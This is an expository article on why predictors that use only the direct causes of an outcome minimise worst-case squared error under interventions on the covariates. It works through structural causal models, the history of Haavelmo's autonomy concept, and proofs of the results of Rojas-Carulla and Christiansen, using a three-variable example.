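# Worst-case optimality of predictors that use only the causes of the outcome

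## Prediction when the data change: the setting and the terms

A predictor is a rule that estimates an outcome Y from other observable variables, the covariates X. The usual way to find one is least squares, which chooses the rule with the smallest average squared error on past data. That rule also does well on new data from the same source. Often, though, the new data come from a different source, or the source has changed. Statisticians call this distribution shift. One well-known response is to predict Y only from its direct causes and ignore every other covariate, however strongly it correlates with Y. A theorem shows that if the covariates may change in arbitrary ways, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than this causal predictor. When the theorem's premises fail, other predictors can do better.

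A predictor that ignores a useful variable discards information that helps on the data at hand, but it can be the safest choice when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an image classifier learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a rule that sorts pictures by the colour of the landscape makes few mistakes on them. The same rule would misclassify a cow on a sandy beach. The best predictor on the training data can therefore be among the worst after a change.

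### Structural causal models

Whether a predictor still works after the data change depends on how the data arise. A structural causal model describes how they arise with one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for the influences the model leaves out. Unlike the equations of ordinary algebra, these have a direction, because the right-hand side produces the left-hand side.

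A variable's direct causes are its causal parents, and it is their child. Its descendants are its children, their children and so on. The parents and descendants of the outcome Y matter most for prediction.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) uses the example of a car insurer who sets premiums from the predicted probability that a customer will file a claim. The insurer has two covariates, the number of safety features in the car and the car's colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features are a cause of them. A driver who installs another safety feature changes both the prediction and the true probability of a claim, while a driver who picks a car of another colour changes only the prediction.

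So the number of safety features is a parent of Y and colour is not. Colour could still correlate with claims. Suppose that young drivers like red cars and also have more accidents. Then age is a parent of both colour and Y, and colour is neither a parent nor a child of Y. A garage's repair invoice would be a child of Y. It is strong evidence that a claim occurred, but it arrives too late to help set a premium.

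### Interventions and environments

An intervention is a change to one or more equations of the model that leaves the other equations as they were.

The simplest intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. If a regulator orders that every car have exactly five safety features, the equation "number of features = 5" replaces the old equation for that variable, which may have included price and the buyer's caution. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory, writes this intervention as do(X = 5), where X is the number of features.

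A shift intervention keeps the old equation and adds a quantity v to the result. If every manufacturer adds one safety feature to each model, cars that would have had three now have four, cars that would have had five now have six, and cautious buyers still choose more features for the same reasons as before. The quantity v may be constant or random, and by default it is independent of all the noise terms.

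One can also replace the equation with a different one. For example, customers may notice, after a few tries on the insurer's website, that white cars get lower quotes. Their choice of colour then depends on the quote instead of on taste. Kühne and his co-authors model this kind of reaction as a game between the insurer and the customers, in which the new equation may include additional variables and new noise. The new equation may also be a constant, so setting a value is a special case of replacement, as is choosing the colour at random.

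None of these interventions changes the equation for Y. This is a substantive assumption, since a law that changes what counts as a valid claim would violate it. No choice of covariates would then make the old predictor safe.

Each distribution of the data that can occur, with or without an intervention, is an environment. In practice an environment is usually, for example, a site, a period or an experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries. These are the observed environments, but the predictor may have to work in all the other countries too. With economic data, the observed environments might be blocks of past years, and the predictor has to work in future years.

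### Risk and the worst case

The risk of a predictor f in an environment e is its expected squared error there, E[(Y − f(X))²], with the expectation taken under the distribution of e. (For a yes-or-no outcome such as a claim, where f is a probability, this is the Brier score familiar from weather forecasting.) The worst-case risk of f is its largest risk over a stated set of environments. A minimax predictor is one with the smallest worst-case risk, that is, a solution of

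$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]$$

where the calligraphic E is the set of environments. The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound. It does the job of a maximum in cases where the risk creeps up towards a limit without reaching it, and it is infinite if the risk can grow for ever.

The uncertainty set is the set of distributions over which one takes the worst case. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two ways to specify it. Many robust methods include every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, for some measure of distance between distributions. The causal approach instead includes the distributions that result from a class of interventions. These all share the same equation for Y, but they can lie very far from the training distribution by any usual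 measure, because the shifts can be very large. A large distance does not harm a predictor that relies only on what the environments have in common, and the equation for Y can change even when the distance is small.

The word "minimax" therefore has a definite meaning only once the uncertainty set is specified, and the same is true of the claim that "the causal predictor is optimal". If the set contains only the undisturbed distribution, then the minimax predictor, as Christiansen and his co-authors point out, is the conditional mean of Y given all the covariates, causes and non-causes alike. Ordinary regression is thus minimax for the smallest possible set. At the other extreme, Arjovsky and his co-authors let the set contain every possible experimental condition, real or hypothetical, and give switching off the Sun as an example.

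Between these extremes, the better predictor can differ from one environment to another. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) simulated an outcome Y with one observed cause, one unobserved cause and a further covariate that does not affect Y but depends on both causes. Adding that covariate to the predictor lowered the error while its relationship to the unobserved cause was unchanged, but raised the error once they added enough noise to the covariate.

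### A three-variable example

The smallest model that shows the problem has one cause of Y and one effect of Y:

- Y = X1 + e
- X2 = Y + n + v

Here X1, e and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and v is a shift of X2 that equals 0 in the undisturbed data. Y's only parent is X1, and its only child is X2.

Consider the predictor aX1 + bX2 on undisturbed data. Substituting the equations, its error is

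Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)e − bn.

The three terms are independent, so the risk is (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². Setting a = 1 − b makes the first square zero, and the sum of the other two is smallest at b = 1/2, so a = 1/2 as well. Least squares therefore gives the predictor X1/2 + X2/2, with error (e − n)/2 and risk 1/2. The predictor that uses X1 alone has error e and risk 1.

The effect X2 helps predict Y because it carries information about e, the part of Y that X1 does not explain. The difference X2 − X1 equals e + n, where n is noise with the same variance as e, so the best linear estimate of e is half that difference. If all the noise is Gaussian, no nonlinear rule improves on this. The best multiple of X2 alone is (2/3)X2, and its risk is 2/3, which is lower than the risk of predicting from X1 alone.

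Now disturb X2, either by shifting it by 10 or by setting it to 10, and keep the weights from the undisturbed data.

| Predictor | Risk, undisturbed | Risk, X2 shifted by 10 | Risk, X2 set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1/2 + X2/2 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 26.25 |
| (2/3)X2 | 0.67 | 45.11 | 46.44 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two best predictors on the undisturbed data are now the two worst, and both do worse than a rule that ignores the data. A shift of 10 is large, about six times the standard deviation of X2, so the table doesn't show how the predictors do under milder changes.

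Arjovsky and colleagues use the same equations but give X1 and e a general variance σ². The least-squares weights are then 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2. Both weights are 1/2 at σ² = 1, as above, but the weight on X2, the effect, rises to 10/11 at σ² = 10 and 20/21 at σ² = 20. Least squares therefore puts more weight on the unsafe variable as the outcome gets noisier. Regression on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 for every σ².

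### Where the idea comes from

All of this assumes that the equation for Y stays the same while other equations change. Economists discussed this assumption in the 1930s and 1940s under the name autonomy. Trygve Haavelmo treated it carefully in "The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws", a chapter of his *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), where he credits the term and many of the ideas to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

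Haavelmo illustrates this with a car. On a flat, dry road, one can measure a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. This relation is good enough for driving, but it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics describe some parts of the car's mechanism whatever happens in the others, so they have a high degree of autonomy, while the throttle relation has very little.

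Haavelmo also put the point formally. Solving a system of equations expresses some variables as functions of the rest, and the solved version describes the data just as well as the original. If we then replace one of the original equations, the others still hold, by definition, but in general the whole solved version changes. He called a relation that combines several equations confluent, and noted that it can never be more autonomous than the equations behind it.

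The least-squares predictor in the three-variable example is confluent in this sense. With v = 0, the two equations give Y = X1 + e and Y = X2 − n. Their average, Y = X1/2 + X2/2 + (e − n)/2, is the regression. Because it depends on both equations, it no longer holds when the equation for X2 changes, whereas Y = X1 + e still does.

Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to a class of possible changes. The larger the class of structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. He distinguished this from how long a relation actually lasts, since a relation with little autonomy can persist for decades if nothing disturbs it. He did not think mathematics could identify the autonomous equations, because any number of derived systems fit the same data. Finding them was "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art."

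Later economists used "autonomous" in different senses. According to a speaker in the discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Frisch meant that a feature such as a parameter stays fixed when other things change, while Tjalling Koopmans meant that a relation can be taken out of one model and inserted in another. The worst-case theorems need Frisch's sense.

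The step from autonomy to a calculus of interventions also began with Haavelmo. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces it to a 1943 paper in which a government holds national income at a chosen level by adjusting its spending. Haavelmo modelled the policy by changing one equation and keeping the rest. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation for the manipulated variable, and this became the do-operator.

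Robert Lucas raised the best-known objection in 1976, when he blamed the forecasting failures of large economic models on equations that changed when the policy regime changed. Pearl replies that a policy with side effects is a different intervention, and that the modeller has to include the side effects in it. This answers the logical objection but not the practical one, since someone still has to know what the side effects are.

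Statisticians have since restated autonomy in terms of distributions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the conditional distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than Y. They add that this need not hold if one omits some direct causes.

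## The theorem for arbitrary interventions and its proof

To prove that predicting from the parents gives the smallest worst-case risk, we need to know both that Y keeps its distribution given its parents and how the other covariates can behave in the worst case.

### Why the parents keep their relation to Y

Suppose Y = h(X_pa, e), where X_pa stands for the parents of Y and e is a noise term independent of them. When the parents take the value x, Y equals h(x, e), so its distribution depends only on h and the distribution of e. Interventions on variables other than Y change neither, so Y has the same distribution given X_pa = x in every environment. Bühlmann states this as a proposition, calls the proof trivial and credits the insight to Haavelmo's 1943 paper.

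The proof depends mainly on the premise that e is independent of the parents in every environment. In a structural causal model with independent noise terms and no causal loops, one can check this by tracing each parent back through its equation, then through the equations of its own parents, and so on. Each parent is a function of its own noise term and those of its ancestors. Y is not one of those ancestors, so e does not appear. An intervention may replace any of these equations, and the same argument applies to the new ones, provided that they create no loop. The count of safety features would depend on e, however, if the insurer took it only at the end of the year and drivers fitted more features after an accident, because the count would then be partly an effect of Y.

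Bühlmann's version needs less than a full model. Only Y must have an equation. The covariates may have any joint distribution, and hidden variables may act on them as long as they do not also act on Y. (A hidden common cause of Y and a parent would make e depend on that parent.)

In the three-variable example, Y has mean x and variance 1 given X1 = x under any intervention on X1 or X2. But an intervention on X2 can change the mean of Y given both X1 and X2. If the noise is Gaussian, that mean is (X1 + X2)/2 without an intervention, (X1 + X2 − 10)/2 if the intervention shifts X2 by 10, and X1 if a random draw replaces X2.

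A set of covariates is invariant if the distribution of Y given that set is the same in every environment considered. The parents of Y are therefore always an invariant set when the interventions leave Y's equation unchanged, but there may be others. For example, if the environments differ only in the distribution of X1, then {X1, X2} is also invariant, because the equations for Y and X2 do not change.

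### A fixed distribution does not mean a fixed error

Let S be an invariant set and let f_S be the regression of Y on X_S, which gives the conditional mean of Y given X_S. The risk of f_S in an environment is the average of the conditional variance Var(Y | X_S). This variance is the same function of X_S in every environment, but the distribution of X_S can differ between environments, so the average can change.

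Kühne and colleagues point out that if the noise is additive, the parent regression has the same risk in every environment. With Y = g(X_pa) + e, the conditional variance of Y is Var(e) at every value of the parents, so the risk is always Var(e). This is why X1 had risk 1 in every environment of the earlier table.

The insurer's outcome is not of this kind. A customer with claim probability p contributes a risk of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 5% and 0.21 when p is 30%. If a cost-cutting manufacturer removes safety features from its cars and so raises some customers' claim probability from 5% to 30%, the causal predictor still predicts every customer's probability correctly, but its risk on those customers more than quadruples.

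Additive noise in Y's equation guarantees a constant risk only for the regression on Y's parents. Kühne et al. simulated a nonlinear model in which Y had two parents, additive noise with variance 0.16, and a child whose equation could not be changed. The parents and this child together formed an invariant set. A simulated opponent shifted one of the parents and a different child of Y. The true risk of the parent regression stayed at 0.16. The regression that also used the first child had a lower risk, but that risk rose as larger shifts were allowed, because the opponent pushed Y towards values at which the child was less informative about Y.

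A constant risk is also not necessarily small. As long as only X2 changes, the rule "always 0" has a constant risk of 2. The predictor X1 has a constant risk of 1, but if X2 never shifts by more than 1, X1/2 + X2/2 has a lower risk, at most 0.75. So neither invariance nor a constant risk is enough to make the parent regression optimal.

### What the theorem states

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, supplied the missing step. They consider several training environments and one new environment, for which the predictor must work although nobody has yet seen any outcomes there. They make three assumptions:

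- **A1.** For some set S of covariates, the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all training environments.
- **A1′.** Y has this same distribution given X_S in the new environment.
- **A2.** The relation is linear with additive noise: Y = α·X_S + ε, where ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every environment.

One can test A1 on the training data, but not A1′, which concerns data that do not exist yet. The paper calls A1′ a strong assumption and takes the view that nothing substantial can be proved about unseen environments without an assumption of this type. A1′ is still weaker than covariate shift, the usual assumption in the field, which requires the same stability for the set of all covariates. The parents of Y satisfy A1 and A1′ whenever the environments differ by interventions that leave Y's equation unchanged. They may not satisfy A2, since a causal relation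 need not be linear.

The uncertainty set, here called P(S), contains every distribution of the covariates and Y under which Y has the same distribution given X_S as in the training data. So A1′ is built into the set. Let N denote the covariates outside S. In terms of densities, the members of P(S) are all the distributions of the form

$$q(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S)\; q(x_N \mid x_S, y)$$

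where the middle factor is fixed and the two outer ones are free. In the three-variable example with S = {X1}, the cause X1 may have any distribution at all. X2 may be almost an exact copy of Y, or almost its negative, or pure noise.

When S is the set of parents, these are the distributions that arbitrary interventions on the covariates can produce. We can obtain any of them by drawing the parents from q(x_S), generating Y from its equation, and then generating the other covariates from the parents and Y according to the last factor. As a technical condition, all the distributions must have densities with respect to one fixed product measure. If the variables are continuous, this excludes setting X2 to exactly 10 but allows drawing it from a very narrow distribution around 10.

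The paper contains two versions of the result:

- **Theorem 1 (linear).** Under A1 and A2, f_S has the smallest worst-case risk over P(S) among all linear predictors.
- **Theorem 4 (nonlinear).** Under A1, f_S has the smallest worst-case risk over P(S) among all continuous predictors.

Because Theorem 4 compares only continuous functions, f_S must be continuous to count as a solution. Kühne and his co-authors later removed this restriction by proving the result for all measurable functions, which include practically any rule one could write down. They also extended it from squared error to other losses for which the conditional mean is the best forecast, such as the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no outcomes.

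### The proof

For any rival predictor f and any distribution Q in P(S), the aim is to find a distribution P in P(S) under which f does at least as badly as f_S does under Q. If such a P exists for every Q, the worst case of f cannot be better than that of f_S.

**Building P.** Keep the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q, keep the joint distribution of X_N from Q, and make the two independent of each other:

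$$p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y)\; q(x_N)$$

If Q were a very long spreadsheet with one row per case, one could produce P by leaving the X_S and Y columns alone and shuffling the rows of the X_N columns as a block. Each row would then have the X_N values of an unrelated case.

**P is in the set.** The shuffling leaves the columns for X_S and Y unchanged, so the distribution of Y given X_S is also unchanged. The technical condition holds because a product of densities is a density with respect to the product measure.

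**Under P, no predictor beats f_S.** Suppose that the shuffled columns show the value x_N. Since they are independent of the rest, X_S and Y still have the joint distribution that they have under Q. With x_N held fixed, f(X_S, x_N) is just some function of X_S; call it g(X_S). Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-g(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-f_S(X_S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(f_S(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\big]$$

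The cross term is zero because Y − f_S(X_S) has mean zero at every value of X_S. Here the proof relies on invariance. The function f_S is the conditional mean of Y in the training data, and it is also the conditional mean under Q only because Q has the same distribution of Y given X_S. The last term cannot be negative, so g does no better than f_S. This is true for every value x_N, and therefore also on average over them:

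$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-f_S(X_S))^2\big]$$

The worst-case risk of f over P(S) is at least its risk under P, which is at least the risk of f_S under Q. Since Q could be any member of P(S), the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f_S, which proves Theorem 4. Theorem 1 follows because f_S is linear under A2 and every linear function is continuous, so no linear function can beat f_S.

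To apply the construction to the three-variable example, let Q be the undisturbed distribution and S = {X1}. X2 has mean 0 and variance 3 under both Q and P, but under P it is independent of X1 and Y. The predictor aX1 + bX2 therefore has error (1 − a)X1 + e − bX2 and risk (1 − a)² + 1 + 3b² under P.

| Predictor | Risk under Q (undisturbed) | Risk under P (X2 shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| X1/2 + X2/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
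| (2/3)X2 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| always 0 | 2 | 2 |

Least squares does no better under P than the rule that ignores the data.

### What the proof needs

Every variable in this table stays within its usual range. X2 has the same distribution under Q and P, so monitoring X2 alone would not reveal the change. P removes the information that X2 carries about Y. The theorem covers very large disturbances, since P(S) contains them, but its proof does not use their size.

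The theorem requires the uncertainty set to contain, along with each distribution Q, a version of Q in which the other covariates are decoupled. It is enough that X_N carries no further information about Y once X_S is known, and that X_S keeps the distribution it has under Q; full independence is not necessary. Under these conditions, f_S is the best predictor from all the covariates, and its risk is the same as under Q. An intervention that brings this about when X_S consists of the parents of Y is a decoupling intervention. Examples are setting X2 to 10 and choosing X2 by lottery.

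The parent regression can therefore be minimax over far smaller sets than P(S). With additive noise, a set of two environments is enough, such as Q and P in the table above, because X1 has risk 1 in both and no predictor has a risk below 1 under P. Christiansen and colleagues also base one of their results on a single intervention of this sort.

Unlike shuffling X2, shifting it by 10 does not decouple it from Y, because X2 − 10 is as informative about Y after the shift as X2 was before. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and the set contains only the undisturbed distribution and this shift. A rule can then check whether X2 − X1 exceeds 5, subtract 10 from X2 if it does, and apply the least-squares weights. This rule almost always identifies the environment correctly, and its risk is about 0.505 in both environments, compared with 1 for the predictor X1. This example does not cover unbounded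 shifts.

### Every set of covariates has its own theorem

Nothing in the proof requires S to be the set of parents. The argument works for any set of covariates, provided that the uncertainty set contains the distributions that share Y's distribution given *that* set. With a single training environment, A1 is true of every S, because there is nothing to compare. All four predictors in the table are therefore minimax, each over its own uncertainty set (again with Gaussian noise):

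| Predictor | S | What all distributions in P(S) have in common | Worst-case risk over P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | no covariates | the distribution of Y | 2 |
| X1 | X1 | Y given X1 | 1 |
| (2/3)X2 | X2 | Y given X2 | 0.67 |
| X1/2 + X2/2 | X1 and X2 | Y given X1 and X2 | 0.5 |

The worst-case risks in the last column are not comparable, since each is the largest risk over a different set of distributions. These sets are not nested. Shifting the mean of X1 to 50 gives a distribution in P({X1}) but not in the set for "always 0", because the distribution of Y shifts too. A change that makes Y independent of X1 without changing the distribution of Y gives a distribution in the set for "always 0" but not in P({X1}).

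So the theorem does not determine which covariates to use, as Kühne and his co-authors also note. That choice depends on the causal model, which implies that interventions that leave Y's equation unchanged preserve the distribution of Y given its parents. Someone who doubts the model has no reason to prefer P({X1}) to P({X2}), and even someone who accepts it may find P({X1}) too large, because it includes disturbances that cannot happen. For example, if nobody can alter the equation for X2, predicting from X1 alone doubles the risk, from 0.5 to 1, to protect against changes to that equation.

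### When the worst-case risk is infinite

Suppose Y's equation in the example is instead Y = X1 + X1·e, so that the noise grows with the magnitude of X1. X1 is still the only parent, and the conditional mean of Y is still X1, but the conditional variance is now X1². The risk of the parent regression is therefore the mean of X1². The set P({X1}) contains every distribution of X1 with a finite variance, and these variances have no upper limit, so the worst-case risk is infinite.

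By the inequality in the proof, the worst-case risk of every other predictor is infinite too, so all predictors tie. Always predicting 0 is minimax, and so is predicting 1,000 times X2. Theorem 4 is still true, but it gives no reason to prefer one predictor over another. Rojas-Carulla and his co-authors assume only that each variable has a finite variance in each environment, which does not prevent this. Kühne and his co-authors rule it out by assuming that the worst-case risk of f_S is finite. The problem does not arise in Theorem 1, because under A2 the worst-case risk of f_S is the variance of ε. It also does not arise with a yes-or-no outcome, because the squared-error risk of f_S can then never exceed 1/4.

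Even when the worst-case risk is infinite, no predictor has a smaller risk than X1 in a decoupled environment, where X2 carries no further information about Y. This holds for any distribution of X1. This result is more useful than the minimax statement, which only compares infinite suprema.

### Whether other predictors do equally well

Both theorems show that f_S is among the predictors with the smallest worst-case risk, but it is not always the only one. Take Y = X1 + X1·e again, but suppose that X1 always lies between −10 and 10. The worst-case risk of the parent regression is now 100, which it approaches when X1 is close to either end. Consider a rule that predicts 0 when X1 is between −7 and 7, and predicts X1 otherwise. In the middle range its expected squared error is 2·X1², which is at most 98, and outside that range it is the same as for the parent regression. Its worst-case risk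 is therefore also 100, so it is minimax too, although it ignores the only cause of Y in most of the range and is no better than the parent regression in any environment.

With additive noise, any predictor whose worst-case risk is as low as the parent regression's must agree with it, except on cases of probability zero. The parent regression then has the same risk in every environment, and in a decoupled environment it is the conditional mean given all the covariates, which has the lowest possible risk. A rival with an equally good worst case must therefore have the same risk there, and Kühne and his co-authors show that this requires agreeing with the conditional mean, except on cases of probability zero. In the linear example, the risk under shuffling is (1 − a)² + 1 + 3b², which equals 1 only if a = 1 and b = 0.

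Bühlmann states the linear result as an equality between the coefficients that minimise the worst-case risk and the causal coefficients. This is stronger than Theorem 1, but the argument just given proves it for additive noise and a set as large as P(S). *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) also proves uniqueness for linear models, provided that the interventions create unbounded variability in every direction of the covariates.

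## How strong the interventions must be

The parent regression is minimax when X2 is chosen at random, but not when X2 is shifted by exactly 10, because a rule can detect and undo that shift. Many real disturbances, such as an instrument drifting by an unknown amount, fall between these two cases. Christiansen and colleagues give two conditions under which a set of interventions is strong enough for the parent regression to be minimax, and prove both by splitting the risk into three terms.

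### The three terms of the risk

Suppose that Y = f(X) + ε, where the causal function f describes how the covariates affect Y, and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Interventions on the covariates change neither f nor the distribution of ε, but ε may correlate with some of the covariates. In the three-variable example, f(X) is X1 and ε is e, which correlates with X2 because X2 is an effect of Y.

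Let g be any rival predictor. Its error is the sum of f(X) − g(X) and ε. Squaring this sum and averaging after an intervention i gives

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] + \sigma^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\varepsilon\,(f(X)-g(X))\big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between g and the causal function, and σ² is the same for every predictor and every intervention. Only the cross term at the end can be negative, so g can beat f only through that term. It is negative when g tends to exceed f when ε is positive, which requires covariates that carry information about ε.

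When g = f, the squared distance and the cross term are both zero, so the causal function f has risk σ² after every intervention. Therefore, f is minimax if, for every other predictor, some interventions bring that predictor's risk up to σ² or arbitrarily close to it.

In the three-variable example, put weight 1 − b on X1 and b on X2. Then f(X) − g(X) = b(X1 − X2) = −b(e + n + v). If v is independent of the noise and has second moment E[v²] = t², the squared distance is b²(2 + t²), σ² is 1 and the cross term is −2b. The risk is

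1 − 2b + b²(2 + t²) = (1 − b)² + b²(1 + t²).

If the weights do not sum to 1, so that X1 has weight a instead of 1 − b, the risk rises by (1 − a − b)².

### One decoupling intervention is enough

The first condition is that the set contains at least one decoupling intervention. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention "confounding-removing", because in their model any correlation between ε and the covariates comes from hidden variables that act on both. The model also allows covariates that are effects of Y. Substituting the equation for Y gives X2 = X1 + e + n, so we can treat e as a hidden variable that acts on both Y and X2. The rewritten model gives the same distributions as the original, whether or not X2 is shifted.

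After a decoupling intervention, ε is independent of the covariates, so the cross term in the risk of a rival predictor g is 2·E[ε]·E[f(X) − g(X)], which is zero because ε has mean 0. The risk of g is then σ² + E[(f(X) − g(X))²]. The worst-case risk of g is therefore at least σ², and the worst-case risk of f is σ².

The other interventions in the set can be of any strength, provided that they do not change the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise. Because the noise is additive, each of them does not need the decoupled counterpart that the proof of the general theorem required.

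The result allows another rule to match the causal function's worst-case risk and still do better on undisturbed data. Suppose the set contains only the undisturbed distribution and the intervention that sets X2 to exactly 10. Consider a rule that predicts X1 when X2 is exactly 10 and uses the least-squares weights otherwise. Its risk is 1 after the intervention and 0.5 without it, so it has the same worst-case risk as X1 but does better on undisturbed data. An intervention that draws X2 at random from its usual values rules out this kind of tie, because the value of X2 can't then be used to identify the intervention.

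### Unbounded shifts and linear predictors

A shift that is independent of the noise leaves the covariance between e and X2 at 1, however large the shift is, so the cross term stays at −2b. But the squared distance grows with t², so for any fixed b other than 0 it eventually exceeds the cross term, and the rival then does worse than X1. The table shows the risk for several weights b on X2, with weight 1 − b on X1.

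| Weight on X2 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25.50 | 2,500.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.82 | 100.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A positive weight b beats X1 as long as t² is below 2/b − 2. This limit on t is about 1.4 for a weight of 0.5, 4.2 for 0.1 and 14 for 0.01. Every positive weight therefore has a limit, and if the shifts are unlimited, only b = 0 has a finite worst case. (If the shifts have a known finite bound, a small positive weight is better than none, as a later section shows.)

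The same reasoning works for any linear model, even without knowing the cross term. Write D for the squared distance after some intervention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so the cross term cannot be lower than −2σ√D. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big] \;\ge\; D + \sigma^2 - 2\sigma\sqrt{D} \;=\; \big(\sqrt{D}-\sigma\big)^2$$

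If the rival's risk is at most σ², then √D is at most 2σ. Christiansen and colleagues state separately that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, its squared distance from the causal function is at most 4σ² in every environment. This also holds for nonlinear predictors and for any set of interventions on the covariates.

The constant 4 cannot be improved. If n is always 0, X2 equals Y in the undisturbed data, and the predictor 2X2 − X1 equals X1 + 2e. This differs from Y by e, so the predictor's risk is 1, the same as that of X1, and its squared distance from X1 is 4.

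The second condition follows from this bound. Let f(X) = β·X be a linear causal function and g(X) = w·X a linear rival, and let d = β − w be the difference of their weights. The squared distance is then

$$D = d^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_i[XX^{\top}]\,d \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[XXᵀ] of second moments. This eigenvalue is the smallest mean square that a weighted sum of the covariates can have if the squares of the weights add up to 1. If it has no upper limit over the set of interventions, D has none either, unless d is zero. The risk of every linear rival is then unbounded, so the causal function is the only minimax solution among linear predictors.

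Christiansen and colleagues note that the set of all shifts of the covariates, including random ones, satisfies the condition. A random shift whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance t², adds t² to every eigenvalue. A fixed shift adds the same vector to every case. It raises the mean square of weighted sums in its own direction but not of those at right angles to it, so with two or more covariates, fixed shifts alone cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue without limit. The conclusion still holds for fixed shifts, because the proof requires only that, for each direction d, the set contains interventions that make the mean square of d·X as large as we like. These interventions can differ from one direction to another.

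### Shifts in only some directions

The three-variable example does not meet the eigenvalue condition, because nothing shifts X1. The variance of X1 stays at 1, so the smallest eigenvalue can never exceed 1. It is 0.59 without a shift and approaches 1 as t grows. If X1 could also receive unlimited independent shifts, the condition would hold.

The bound of 4σ² still limits the possible rivals, because a rival can match the causal function only if the mean square of d·X is bounded over the set. With weights a on X1 and b on X2, d·X is (1 − a)X1 − bX2, and its mean square is bounded only if b = 0. The unlimited shift of X2 therefore forces the weight on X2 to be 0 but doesn't determine the weight on X1. The best weight on X1 is 1 because X1 is uncorrelated with e, which makes the risk (1 − a)² + 1 when b = 0.

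In other models, the open weights differ from their causal values. For example, suppose Y had a second effect X3 = Y + m, where m is independent noise of variance 1, and nothing could disturb X3. The predictor X1/2 + X3/2 would then have risk 0.5 however far X2 shifted.

Sometimes the shifts fix only a combination of weights. Kühne and colleagues construct such a case. Y has no parents and is pure noise, and there are two covariates:

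- U = Y + noise + v
- W = noise + v

All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1, and the same shift v acts on both covariates. Because Y has no parents, the causal predictor is the constant 0, with risk 1. When v is unlimited, a weighted sum of U and W has finite worst-case risk only if its weights add up to 0. Such sums are multiples of U − W, in which v cancels. The best of them is (U − W)/3, with risk 2/3 for every v. Laboratories do the same when they subtract a blank measurement, which contains the background signal but not the substance of interest.

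The advantage depends on the two shifts being equal. Kühne and colleagues add an environment in which fresh noise replaces U while v still acts on W. U − W then contains v but no information about Y, and the risk of (U − W)/3 is 1 + (2 + v²)/9, which is 1.22 if v = 0 and 12.33 if v = 10. With this one decoupling intervention in the set, the constant 0 is minimax again.

### Nonlinear rules

The eigenvalue condition applies only to linear predictors, which must give X2 the same weight whatever its value. A nonlinear predictor might instead use X2 when its value looks normal and ignore it otherwise. That would work against a set with a few known shifts, but it fails in the three-variable example if v can be any real number and the noise is Gaussian.

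Let R(g, v) be the risk of a rule g when the shift is v. The worst-case risk over all v is at least the average of R(g, v) under any probability distribution on v, because the largest of a set of numbers is at least as large as their average. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t², this average is the risk of g in a single environment where each case has its own v drawn from that distribution.

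In that environment all the variables are jointly Gaussian, so the best possible prediction is linear. The covariates tell us about e only through X2 − X1 = e + n + v, which has variance 2 + t² and covariance 1 with e. The best estimate of e is therefore (X2 − X1)/(2 + t²), and it lowers the risk from 1 to 1 − 1/(2 + t²). Hence, for every rule g,

$$\sup_{v}\, R(g,v) \;\ge\; \int R(g,v)\,\pi_t(v)\,dv \;\ge\; \frac{1+t^2}{2+t^2}$$

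where π_t is the density of the Gaussian distribution. The lower bound is 0.67 for t = 1, 0.91 for t = 3, 0.990 for t = 10 and 0.9999 for t = 100. Since the inequality holds for every t, the worst-case risk of g is at least 1, which is the risk of X1. So no rule, however complicated, has a better worst case than X1.

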